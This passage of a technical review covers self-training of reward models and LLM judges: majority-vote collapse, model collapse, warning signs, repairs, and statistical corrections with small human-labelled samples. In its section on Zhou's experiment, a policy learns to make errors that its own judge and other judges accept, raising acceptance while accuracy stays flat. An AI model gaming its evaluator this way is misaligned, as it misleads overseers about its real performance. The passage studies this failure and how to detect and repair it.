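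Lin and colleagues also looked at the problems that Llama ended up getting wrong. On these problems, the correct answer won the vote at about 58% of the steps early in training and almost never in the final third. Problems that began to get worse rarely recovered. In the theorems' terms, this fits a failure of expansion, where nothing connects these problems to others whose labels could correct them. However, no one measured the neighbourhoods, and the moving labels could explain the losses equally well.

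### Wrong answers that a judge accepts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) used Qwen3-4B both to answer school mathematics questions and to judge its own answers without a reference solution. In each of two iterations, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The answer format suppressed step-by-step reasoning, which kept accuracy low and left many errors for the judge to catch.

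On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct went from 21% to 20%. In a longer run of five iterations, the acceptance rate stayed near 90% and accuracy was still roughly flat. A control run that instead rewarded correct answers raised accuracy by three points and did not change the judge's acceptance rate, so the judge's reward caused the inflated acceptance rate.

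This can happen without any change in the judge. Zhou froze the original judge and tested it only on wrong answers. It accepted 65% of those from before training and 89% of those from after. The policy had learned to make errors that the judge missed more often, which is a failure of stable data.

Independence failed too, though less decisively. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the new errors:

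| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

All three families accepted 581 of the wrong answers, whereas independent judges with the same acceptance rates would all have accepted about 497, or 47%. Most of the problem is therefore that each judge accepted so many wrong answers, though Zhou emphasises the blind spot they share. Training against the three judges together raised the share of wrong answers that all of them accepted from 41% to 73%.

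The gap between a judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. The gap can reach 80 points when a policy is right 20% of the time, but only 16 when it is right 84% of the time. Zhou found a gap of 8.6 points when step-by-step reasoning was allowed and accuracy was 84%.

### A judge that marked its own reasoning

In *RecurSE*, Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B as a judge that checked whether a response met each rule in a list. A copy of the same model, updated at every step, graded the judge's reasoning from 0 to 4, and this grade was the only reward. The training ran for 200 steps and used no human labels.

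| Test | Start | About step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard rules, human-verified | 60.8% | 73.7% | 75.9% |
| All rules, similar prompts | 92.1% | 95.3% | 89.7% |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 82.5% | 85.9% | 82.9% |
| RubricBench (preference pairs) | 76.0% | 79.1% | 77.8% |
| ProfBench (professional tasks) | 73.1% | 74.7% | 71.5% |
| CheckEval (correlation with human ratings of summaries) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

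All the results improved up to about step 130. After that, accuracy on the hard rules kept rising while every other result fell, and three ended below where they had started. A developer who tracked only the hard rules would have kept training. The late decline was much milder in the two other models that Liu and colleagues trained, one of which kept improving on preference pairs.

The copy's grades agreed best with human-verified ones near step 130 and became less accurate afterwards. This is consistent with a lack of independence, since the judge and grader shared all their weights, but using separate weights did not fix the problem. A frozen copy of the original model did worse as a grader, with accuracy on HealthBench rising to 85.0% and then dropping to 76.0%. A larger outside model gave steadier results on the hard rules, but HealthBench accuracy stayed below its starting level.

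Liu and colleagues traced the failure of an earlier version of the method to the grader's answer format. The judge and grader both answered "yes" or "no", so training that made the judge answer "yes" more often also made the grader give higher rewards. Between steps 10 and 100, the judge's share of "yes" answers rose from 73% to 79% and the reward rose from 0.47 to 0.70, while accuracy stayed at 73%. When the grader instead used grades from 0 to 4, the judge's share of "yes" answers stayed near 70% and accuracy rose from 72% to 79%. Only the grader's answer format differed between the runs, so this cause is well established.

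Rewarding the judge for agreeing with its own majority vote also failed. Accuracy on the hard rules rose to 65.3%, then fell to 56.5%, below its starting point. ConsistRM's judge also lost accuracy without its memory of past labels.

### Two older failures

Researchers knew these problems from image classification. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo et al., 2020) describes *confirmation bias*, in which a network fits its own wrong pseudo-labels, grows more confident in them and so produces them again. Two measures reduced it: training on blends of two images and their labels, which smooths the classifier, and guaranteeing each training batch a minimum number of human-labelled images, which anchors the classifier to human labels. Their success is consistent with the view that the wrongly labelled images had too few correctly labelled neighbours,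 but doesn't prove it.

*Model collapse* is a different failure, caused by sampling, that can occur without any wrong labels. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a model on text, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. Rare content was the first to disappear.

Suppose 1% of responses use an unusual but good style, and each new model copies the frequencies of styles in 100 responses from the last one. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 has that style, in which case no later model will produce it. After ten generations, the chance that the style has disappeared is about 84%, even if every response was excellent.

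Model collapse violates the stable-data condition by construction. Ding treats it as related to majority-vote collapse but distinct, because model collapse occurs across generations of models, whereas the majority-vote reward depends on the model being trained. A reward model could suffer from both. If the policy stops producing an unusual kind of response, the reward model no longer receives pairs that contain it, and its judgement of such pairs can change without anyone noticing.

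### Warning signs

Agreement among a model's answers is a poor warning sign of collapse on its own. The answers from Shafayat and colleagues' model agreed almost perfectly after it collapsed, but its self-assigned reward jumped only as accuracy fell, too late to give warning. High agreement can also be harmless, as in He, Zuo and colleagues' runs on 32 problems, which quickly reached near-perfect agreement and stayed accurate.

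Lin and colleagues measured the *flip rate*, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It rose at first, then dropped before accuracy did. For Llama on MATH-500, 41.1% of sampled answers were correct while the flip rate was high, and 3.3% were correct after it dropped. Developers can measure the flip rate without human labels, but it also drops when a model settles on the right answer, so they cannot tell from a low value alone whether the model has collapsed.

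The speed of learning may also help predict collapse. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained models on only eight mathematics problems with correct answers. Llama-3.2-3B came within 1% of its maximum reward after 55 steps, by which point it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-1.5B took 170 steps and gained 32.1 points. They interpret fast saturation as memorisation. Because the rewards were correct, the experiment is only indirect evidence about pseudo-labels.

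**Entropy** moved in both directions. It fell faster under majority voting than under training with correct answers, but Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote almost random text before its answer, which means high entropy. Starting entropy was more informative. He, Zuo and colleagues found that in two model families, the base version started with higher entropy and collapsed sooner than the fine-tuned version. This agrees with Ding's theory, in which undecided models are vulnerable to collapse.

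Changes in **response length** depended on the reward and the model. Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding model more than doubled the length of its responses. When Zhou repeated the self-play experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the judge's acceptance rate rose in three of five runs, and in those three the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. With Qwen, the wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter, so a developer who watched only for longer responses would have missed that case.

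**Label balance** gave a clear signal in Liu and colleagues' yes/no version, where the share of "yes" answers rose while accuracy did not. Ding tried to correct the balance by adding a bonus for spreading answers evenly across the training set. This stopped the small Transformer from giving one answer to everything, but the network then collapsed in another shared pattern, and accuracy still fell. For preference pairs in random order, the share of "first is better" labels reveals only a position bias. The share of labels that favor the longer response, and similar counts for other surface cues, would probably be more useful.

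He, Zuo and colleagues suggest measuring how long a model takes to collapse, counted as the number of training steps until fewer than 1% of its self-assigned rewards are accurate. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. Judging whether a reward is accurate requires reference answers, although they say the measure needs none.

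### Repairs

Early stopping is the simplest repair. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, with correct answers. Accuracy on this small set peaked at nearly the same step as accuracy on the other test sets, so stopping there kept most of the gain. Liu and colleagues used 100 prompts with human-verified labels and chose the step with the highest value of

(judge's accuracy + 2 × grader's accuracy)/3.

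This picked out step 130, where the results on other tests were also good. The index there was 0.742, with a 95% interval from 0.685 to 0.797, so 100 prompts can locate the peak only roughly. Including the grader made the index useful, because the judge's own accuracy on those prompts was still rising.

Easier data also helped. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of the DAPO problems on which the original model's answers agreed most, which can be done without knowing the correct answers. The model did not collapse in three passes through these problems, and its accuracy came close to that of training on the whole set with correct answers. The self-assigned reward soon reached about 0.9, so the model had little to gain by becoming more consistent. They caution that a longer run might still collapse. A reward model can similarly be trained only on the pairs it labels with confidence, but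 this filter can also remove the pairs that would have kept it from learning a surface cue.

Lin and colleagues designed TTRL-Guard to intervene while the correct answer could still win the vote. It gives less weight to labels that keep changing and a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips some updates on problems where a contested vote has become one-sided. Compared with plain majority voting, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 24.1% to 29.2% for Llama-3.2-3B, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. The share of problems on which Llama got worse fell from 60.2% to 28.0%. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that safeguards of this type reduce confirmation bias but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers.

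Zhou repaired the judge by making it write down its own answer before assessing the one it was given. Telling the judge to recompute the solution had little effect, and it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Making it write its answer first cut this to 1.2%. As a training reward, Zhou used a stricter version in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three runs, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented inflation, but the policy's accuracy stayed flat.

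Committing first helps only if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it reduced the gap between the 8-billion-parameter judge's approval rate and the true pass rate from 38 to 23 points, but it increased the 1.7-billion-parameter judge's gap from 59 to 64. *JURY-RL* (2026) instead has the majority vote propose an answer and gives the model the usual reward only if a formal proof confirms it. Both repairs require answers that a program can compare or verify. Most preference pairs have no such answer, and Zhou leaves open-ended responses to future work.

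## Correcting pseudo-labels with a small sample of new human labels

Expansion, independent views and margins are assumptions about the data that a developer can rarely check on preference pairs. Another approach, which does not need these assumptions, has people label a small random sample of pairs. The developer measures how the pseudo-labels on that sample differ from the human labels, then subtracts this bias from the pseudo-labels on the whole pool during training.

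### A loss that subtracts the bias

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, apply this idea to averages and other statistics. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, use it as a training loss:

corrected loss = average pseudo-label loss on all pairs − average pseudo-label loss on the human-labelled pairs + average human-label loss on the same pairs.

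The human-labelled pairs are a random sample of the pool, so for any given reward model the two pseudo-label averages have the same expected value. They therefore cancel in expectation, leaving the expected loss on human labels, however inaccurate the pseudo-labels are.

Zhu and colleagues point out that the loss for ordinary self-training on pooled labels has the same three terms, but divides the last two sums by the size of the whole pool instead of the sample. If people label 500 of 10,000 pairs, pooling removes only one twentieth of the bias.

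In the earlier example, a seed model labels 100,000 pairs by always picking the longer response. People prefer the shorter response in 20,000 of those pairs because it is more accurate. Suppose people now label 500 random pairs, 100 of which come from those 20,000. The loss in the table is the share of contradicted labels.

| Rule | Pseudo-labels contradicted, all pairs | Pseudo-labels contradicted, sample | Human labels contradicted, sample | Corrected loss |
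|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the longer response | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Choose the more accurate response | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

The corrected loss favours the accuracy rule over the length rule. Pooling the labels would strongly favour the length rule instead, because it contradicts only 100 of the 100,000 labels, while the accuracy rule contradicts 19,900.

However, the 500 human labels alone would have favoured accuracy just as clearly. Training on human labels alone has the same expected loss as the corrected version, so the pseudo-labels can help only by reducing the random error from a small sample. The correction also can't remove a bias that the annotators share, since it treats their labels as the truth.

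### How much the pseudo-labels add

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer the more detailed response. The model picks it in 70% of 10,000 pairs. In a random sample of 500 of those pairs, the model picks it 72% of the time and people pick it 57% of the time. The corrected estimate is 70 − 72 + 57 = 55%. This is two points below the 57% measured in the sample because the model favours detail two points more often in the sample than in the full set.

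The adjustment helps only if the model predicts individual human labels well. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the exact variance for two-way labels. With n human labels and a very large pool, it is approximately

(disagreement − bias²)/n,

where disagreement is the share of human labels that the model contradicts, and bias is the difference between the model's average and people's. When people split about evenly, the variance from human labels alone is 0.25/n. If the bias is small, the correction therefore adds noise once the model contradicts more than a quarter of the labels.

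Later versions multiply both pseudo-label terms by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. The table shows how many ordinary human labels each label is worth after the correction, assuming an even split, no overall bias and an unlimited pool.

| Human labels the model contradicts | Full correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 30% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
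| 50% | 0.5 | 1.0 |

This is a tight limit for preference data. If a quarter of individual human labels differ from the majority preference, even perfect hard pseudo-labels would make 1,000 human labels only as useful as about 1,300 without pseudo-labels.

In *ABC-Align*, Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove a similar limit for training. Each training step moves the model in a direction estimated from a batch of labels. With n human labels in the batch, no unbiased version of the correction can reduce the variance of that estimate below S/n, however many pseudo-labels are added. S is the variation from human labels that the pseudo-labels can't predict.

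### Results for reward models and policies

ABC-Align gets below the floor by deliberately leaving some of the bias in place. If B is the size of the pseudo-labels' bias in a training step, the best share of it to remove, with a large pool, is

B²/(B² + S/n).

For example, the method removes half of the bias when B² equals S/n, and less when the pseudo-labels are more accurate or there are fewer human labels.

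Frankel and colleagues tested this on a reward model built from Llama-3.2-3B, training only its final scoring layer. They kept the original labels on 5% of about 78,000 pairs and had another reward model label the rest. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs for four labelling models. The last had random weights in its scoring layer. "Unbiased correction" is an earlier method that removes all the bias and adjusts the weight on the pseudo-labels during training.

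| Labelling model's agreement with the original labels | Original labels only | Pooled labels | Unbiased correction | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Pooling did worse than using no pseudo-labels once agreement fell to 66%, but the unbiased correction never did. The last row casts some doubt on ABC-Align's lead. The pseudo-labels there are at chance level and contain no information about preferences, so ABC-Align's five-point gain must have another cause, perhaps a regularising effect or random variation. The same cause may account for part of its gain in the other rows.

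ABC-Align also sets the correction from the overall bias, B. A large bias on a rare kind of pair barely changes B, so the method could leave that bias mostly uncorrected.

In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply the correction to direct preference optimisation. They flipped 40% of the labels at random, then restored the true labels on 20% of the pairs. In a task that rewarded positive film reviews, the policy beat its starting version 83.9% of the time after training on the pooled labels without the correction, 93.3% with it and 96.1% with all the true labels. They did not train a policy on the restored labels alone, so the experiment doesn't show what the pseudo-labels contributed. The wrong labels were random flips rather than a model's own errors, and GPT-4o-mini supplied the "human" preferences in this task. For image generators,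 *DeDPO* (2026) reports that a similar correction matched or exceeded training on full human labels.

The correction can make training unstable, so Zhu and colleagues phased it in. On a set of images with 30% of the labels, accuracy was 28.0% with pooled labels, 28.4% with the full correction from the start and 30.9% when the correction grew steadily. In a test on detecting objects around a car, the correction raised average precision from 11.6 with pooling to 12.3 when one sixteenth of the data had labels, but lowered it from 28.4 to 27.5 when a quarter did.

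### Which pairs people have to label

The two pseudo-label averages cancel only if the human-labelled pairs resemble the pool. Experiments usually guarantee this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), for instance, tests corrections for model judges by revealing 5% to 40% of the human labels uniformly at random. A developer who labels whichever pairs are convenient can't assume that they resemble the pool.

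Labels on an older policy's responses cause the same problem. Xia and colleagues handle this by weighting each human-labelled pair. For each response in the pair, they divide its probability under the policy that generated the pool by its probability under the older policy. The pair's weight is the product of the two ratios. This works only if the older policy generated enough of every kind of response.

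In the earlier example, flattering responses grew from 1% to 80% of a policy's output over three rounds. Of 500 pairs from the original policy, only about 10 would contain one flattering response and one non-flattering response. Such pairs now make up 32% of the pool, so each of the 10 would have to be given about 16 times as much weight. The correction for about a third of the pool would then depend on 10 human choices. Labelling the current policy's responses avoids this problem, and *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) collects new labels as part of the training loop.

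Reusing the seed labels breaks the correction in a different way. A seed model that matches every seed label has no measurable bias on them, so the last two terms of the loss cancel and only the pseudo-label loss remains. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore require a model independent of the labelled sample. Zhu and colleagues suggest training the labelling model on half of the human labels and correcting it with the other half. Over several rounds, each correction needs labels that have not influenced the current labelling model. Reuse does little harm when the model is too simple to memorise its labels, such as a linear predictor with few weights and plenty of data, but a large reward model can memorise them easily.

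Xu and colleagues' PerSPL refits each user's confidence curve on the same comparisons that train the reward model. A model usually separates winners from losers more cleanly on its training pairs than on new ones, so the curves probably overstate how certain the pseudo-labels are.

### How many labels it takes to detect drift

A developer also needs human labels to find out whether a round of self-training has made the model worse, since the warning signs that need no labels are unreliable. Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 68%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, using a separate random sample for each model, the developer needs

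(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.68 × 0.32)/0.02² ≈ 8,400

labelled pairs per sample, and therefore about 8,400 new labels every round.

Testing both models on the same pairs takes far fewer human labels. When the models choose the same response, they are both right or both wrong, so the pair does not affect the difference in accuracy. The developer can compare the models' choices without human labels, then have people label only the pairs where the choices differ.

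| How the developer tests | Pairs per comparison | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Separate samples | 8,400 for each model | 8,400 per round |
| Same pairs, models differ on 20% | 3,900 | 780 |
| Same pairs, models differ on 10% | 2,000 | 200 |
| Same pairs, models differ on 5% | 1,000 | 50 |

These figures refer to agreement with single human labels. If a quarter of those labels differ from the majority preference, a two-point fall in true accuracy lowers agreement by only one point, so detecting it would take about four times as many labels.

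Checking for drift in particular kinds of pair takes even more labels, because each kind needs its own sample. Testing 20 kinds at the 5% level would also produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time if nothing had changed and the tests were independent. Dividing the significance level by 20 keeps that chance to at most 5% but nearly doubles each sample, to about 16,000 pairs per kind with separate samples, or 320,000 in total. With shared pairs and models that differ on 10% of them, the total is about 7,400 labels. Detecting a large drop, such as PairRM's ten points on Chat Hard, would take only about 700 pairs per kind, even with separate samples and the stricter significance level.

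*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a model judge's probabilities to match human preferences within many groups of pairs at once, including groups that nobody specified in advance. Its guarantee covers only groups whose errors show up in the information available to the method, so a developer still has to think about which kinds of pairs the judge might get wrong.

### Human checking at scale

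*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a large system that combines human and model labels, although it does not use the corrected loss. Its developers started with 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. People took part in the first stage, which ran for eight rounds:

1. Train a reward model on pairs labelled by language models, and test it on pairs checked by people.
2. For each pair it gets wrong, retrieve up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. Retrieve fewer for pairs it gets right, down to one if it is very confident.
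3. Have several language models label the retrieved pairs, with similar human-checked pairs in their prompts as examples.
4. Add newly checked pairs to the human set and the other new labels to the training set.

This stage produced about one million pairs. The second stage processed the rest without people.

In the first round, filtering the data with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-checked examples added another 0.9 points. In a separate test on an early version of the data, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the seed model.

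The reward model improved much more when annotators could check the labels better. It gained 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 when they also had notes on the task and on what a good response should do, and 3.2 when they could use search engines and language models as well. Reward models trained on the three groups' data before checking already differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance. The annotators who produced the largest gain also consulted language models, so some of the models' mistakes may have ended up in the human labels.

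The choice of pairs limits which errors the new human labels can reveal. Retrieval starts from errors people have already found, so it tends to find similar ones. In the second stage, the system keeps an existing label without further checking whenever the best reward model agrees with it. If both are wrong, the wrong label stays in the training data.

### Random pairs or disputed pairs

Measuring a reward model's accuracy or correcting its loss requires accounting for errors that models share. Many developers would send people only the pairs on which models disagree or have low confidence, which can miss these errors. Disputed pairs were enough for comparing two versions of a reward model because shared errors do not affect the difference between them.

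In the earlier example, the two judges with overlapping errors disagreed on 200 of 1,000 pairs and were both wrong on another 200. If people label only the 200 disputed pairs, 200 of the other 800 labels are still wrong, and the developer can't tell this from the new labels. A random sample of 200 pairs would include about 160 on which the judges agree. People would contradict the judges on about 40 of those, so the developer would learn that roughly a quarter of the agreed labels are wrong.

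Disputed pairs are a better choice than random pairs for fixing individual labels. Checking all 200 disputed pairs corrects 100 of the first judge's 300 errors, while checking 200 random pairs corrects about 60. No published experiment appears to have compared the two choices in reward-model self-training.

A developer can get some of both benefits by sampling disputed and agreed pairs at different known rates. Suppose people label each disputed pair with a probability of one half and each agreed pair with a probability of one eighth, which takes about 200 labels, split evenly between the two groups. The developer weights each label by the inverse of its pair's sampling probability, so the 25 or so errors that people find among the agreed pairs represent about 200. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also varies how many human labels go to each type of response, to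 get a more precise estimate from the same total number of labels.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses inverse-probability weights to rank language models by combining human votes with a model judge's predictions. The method remains valid when earlier votes influence which models people compare next. It needs less random sampling when the judge is better, which cut evaluation costs by up to 53% in simulations without losing precision. The paper also proves that some random sampling is always necessary unless the judge is perfect. If a developer never asks people to label the pairs on which the models confidently agree, no weighting can correct the models' errors on those pairs.
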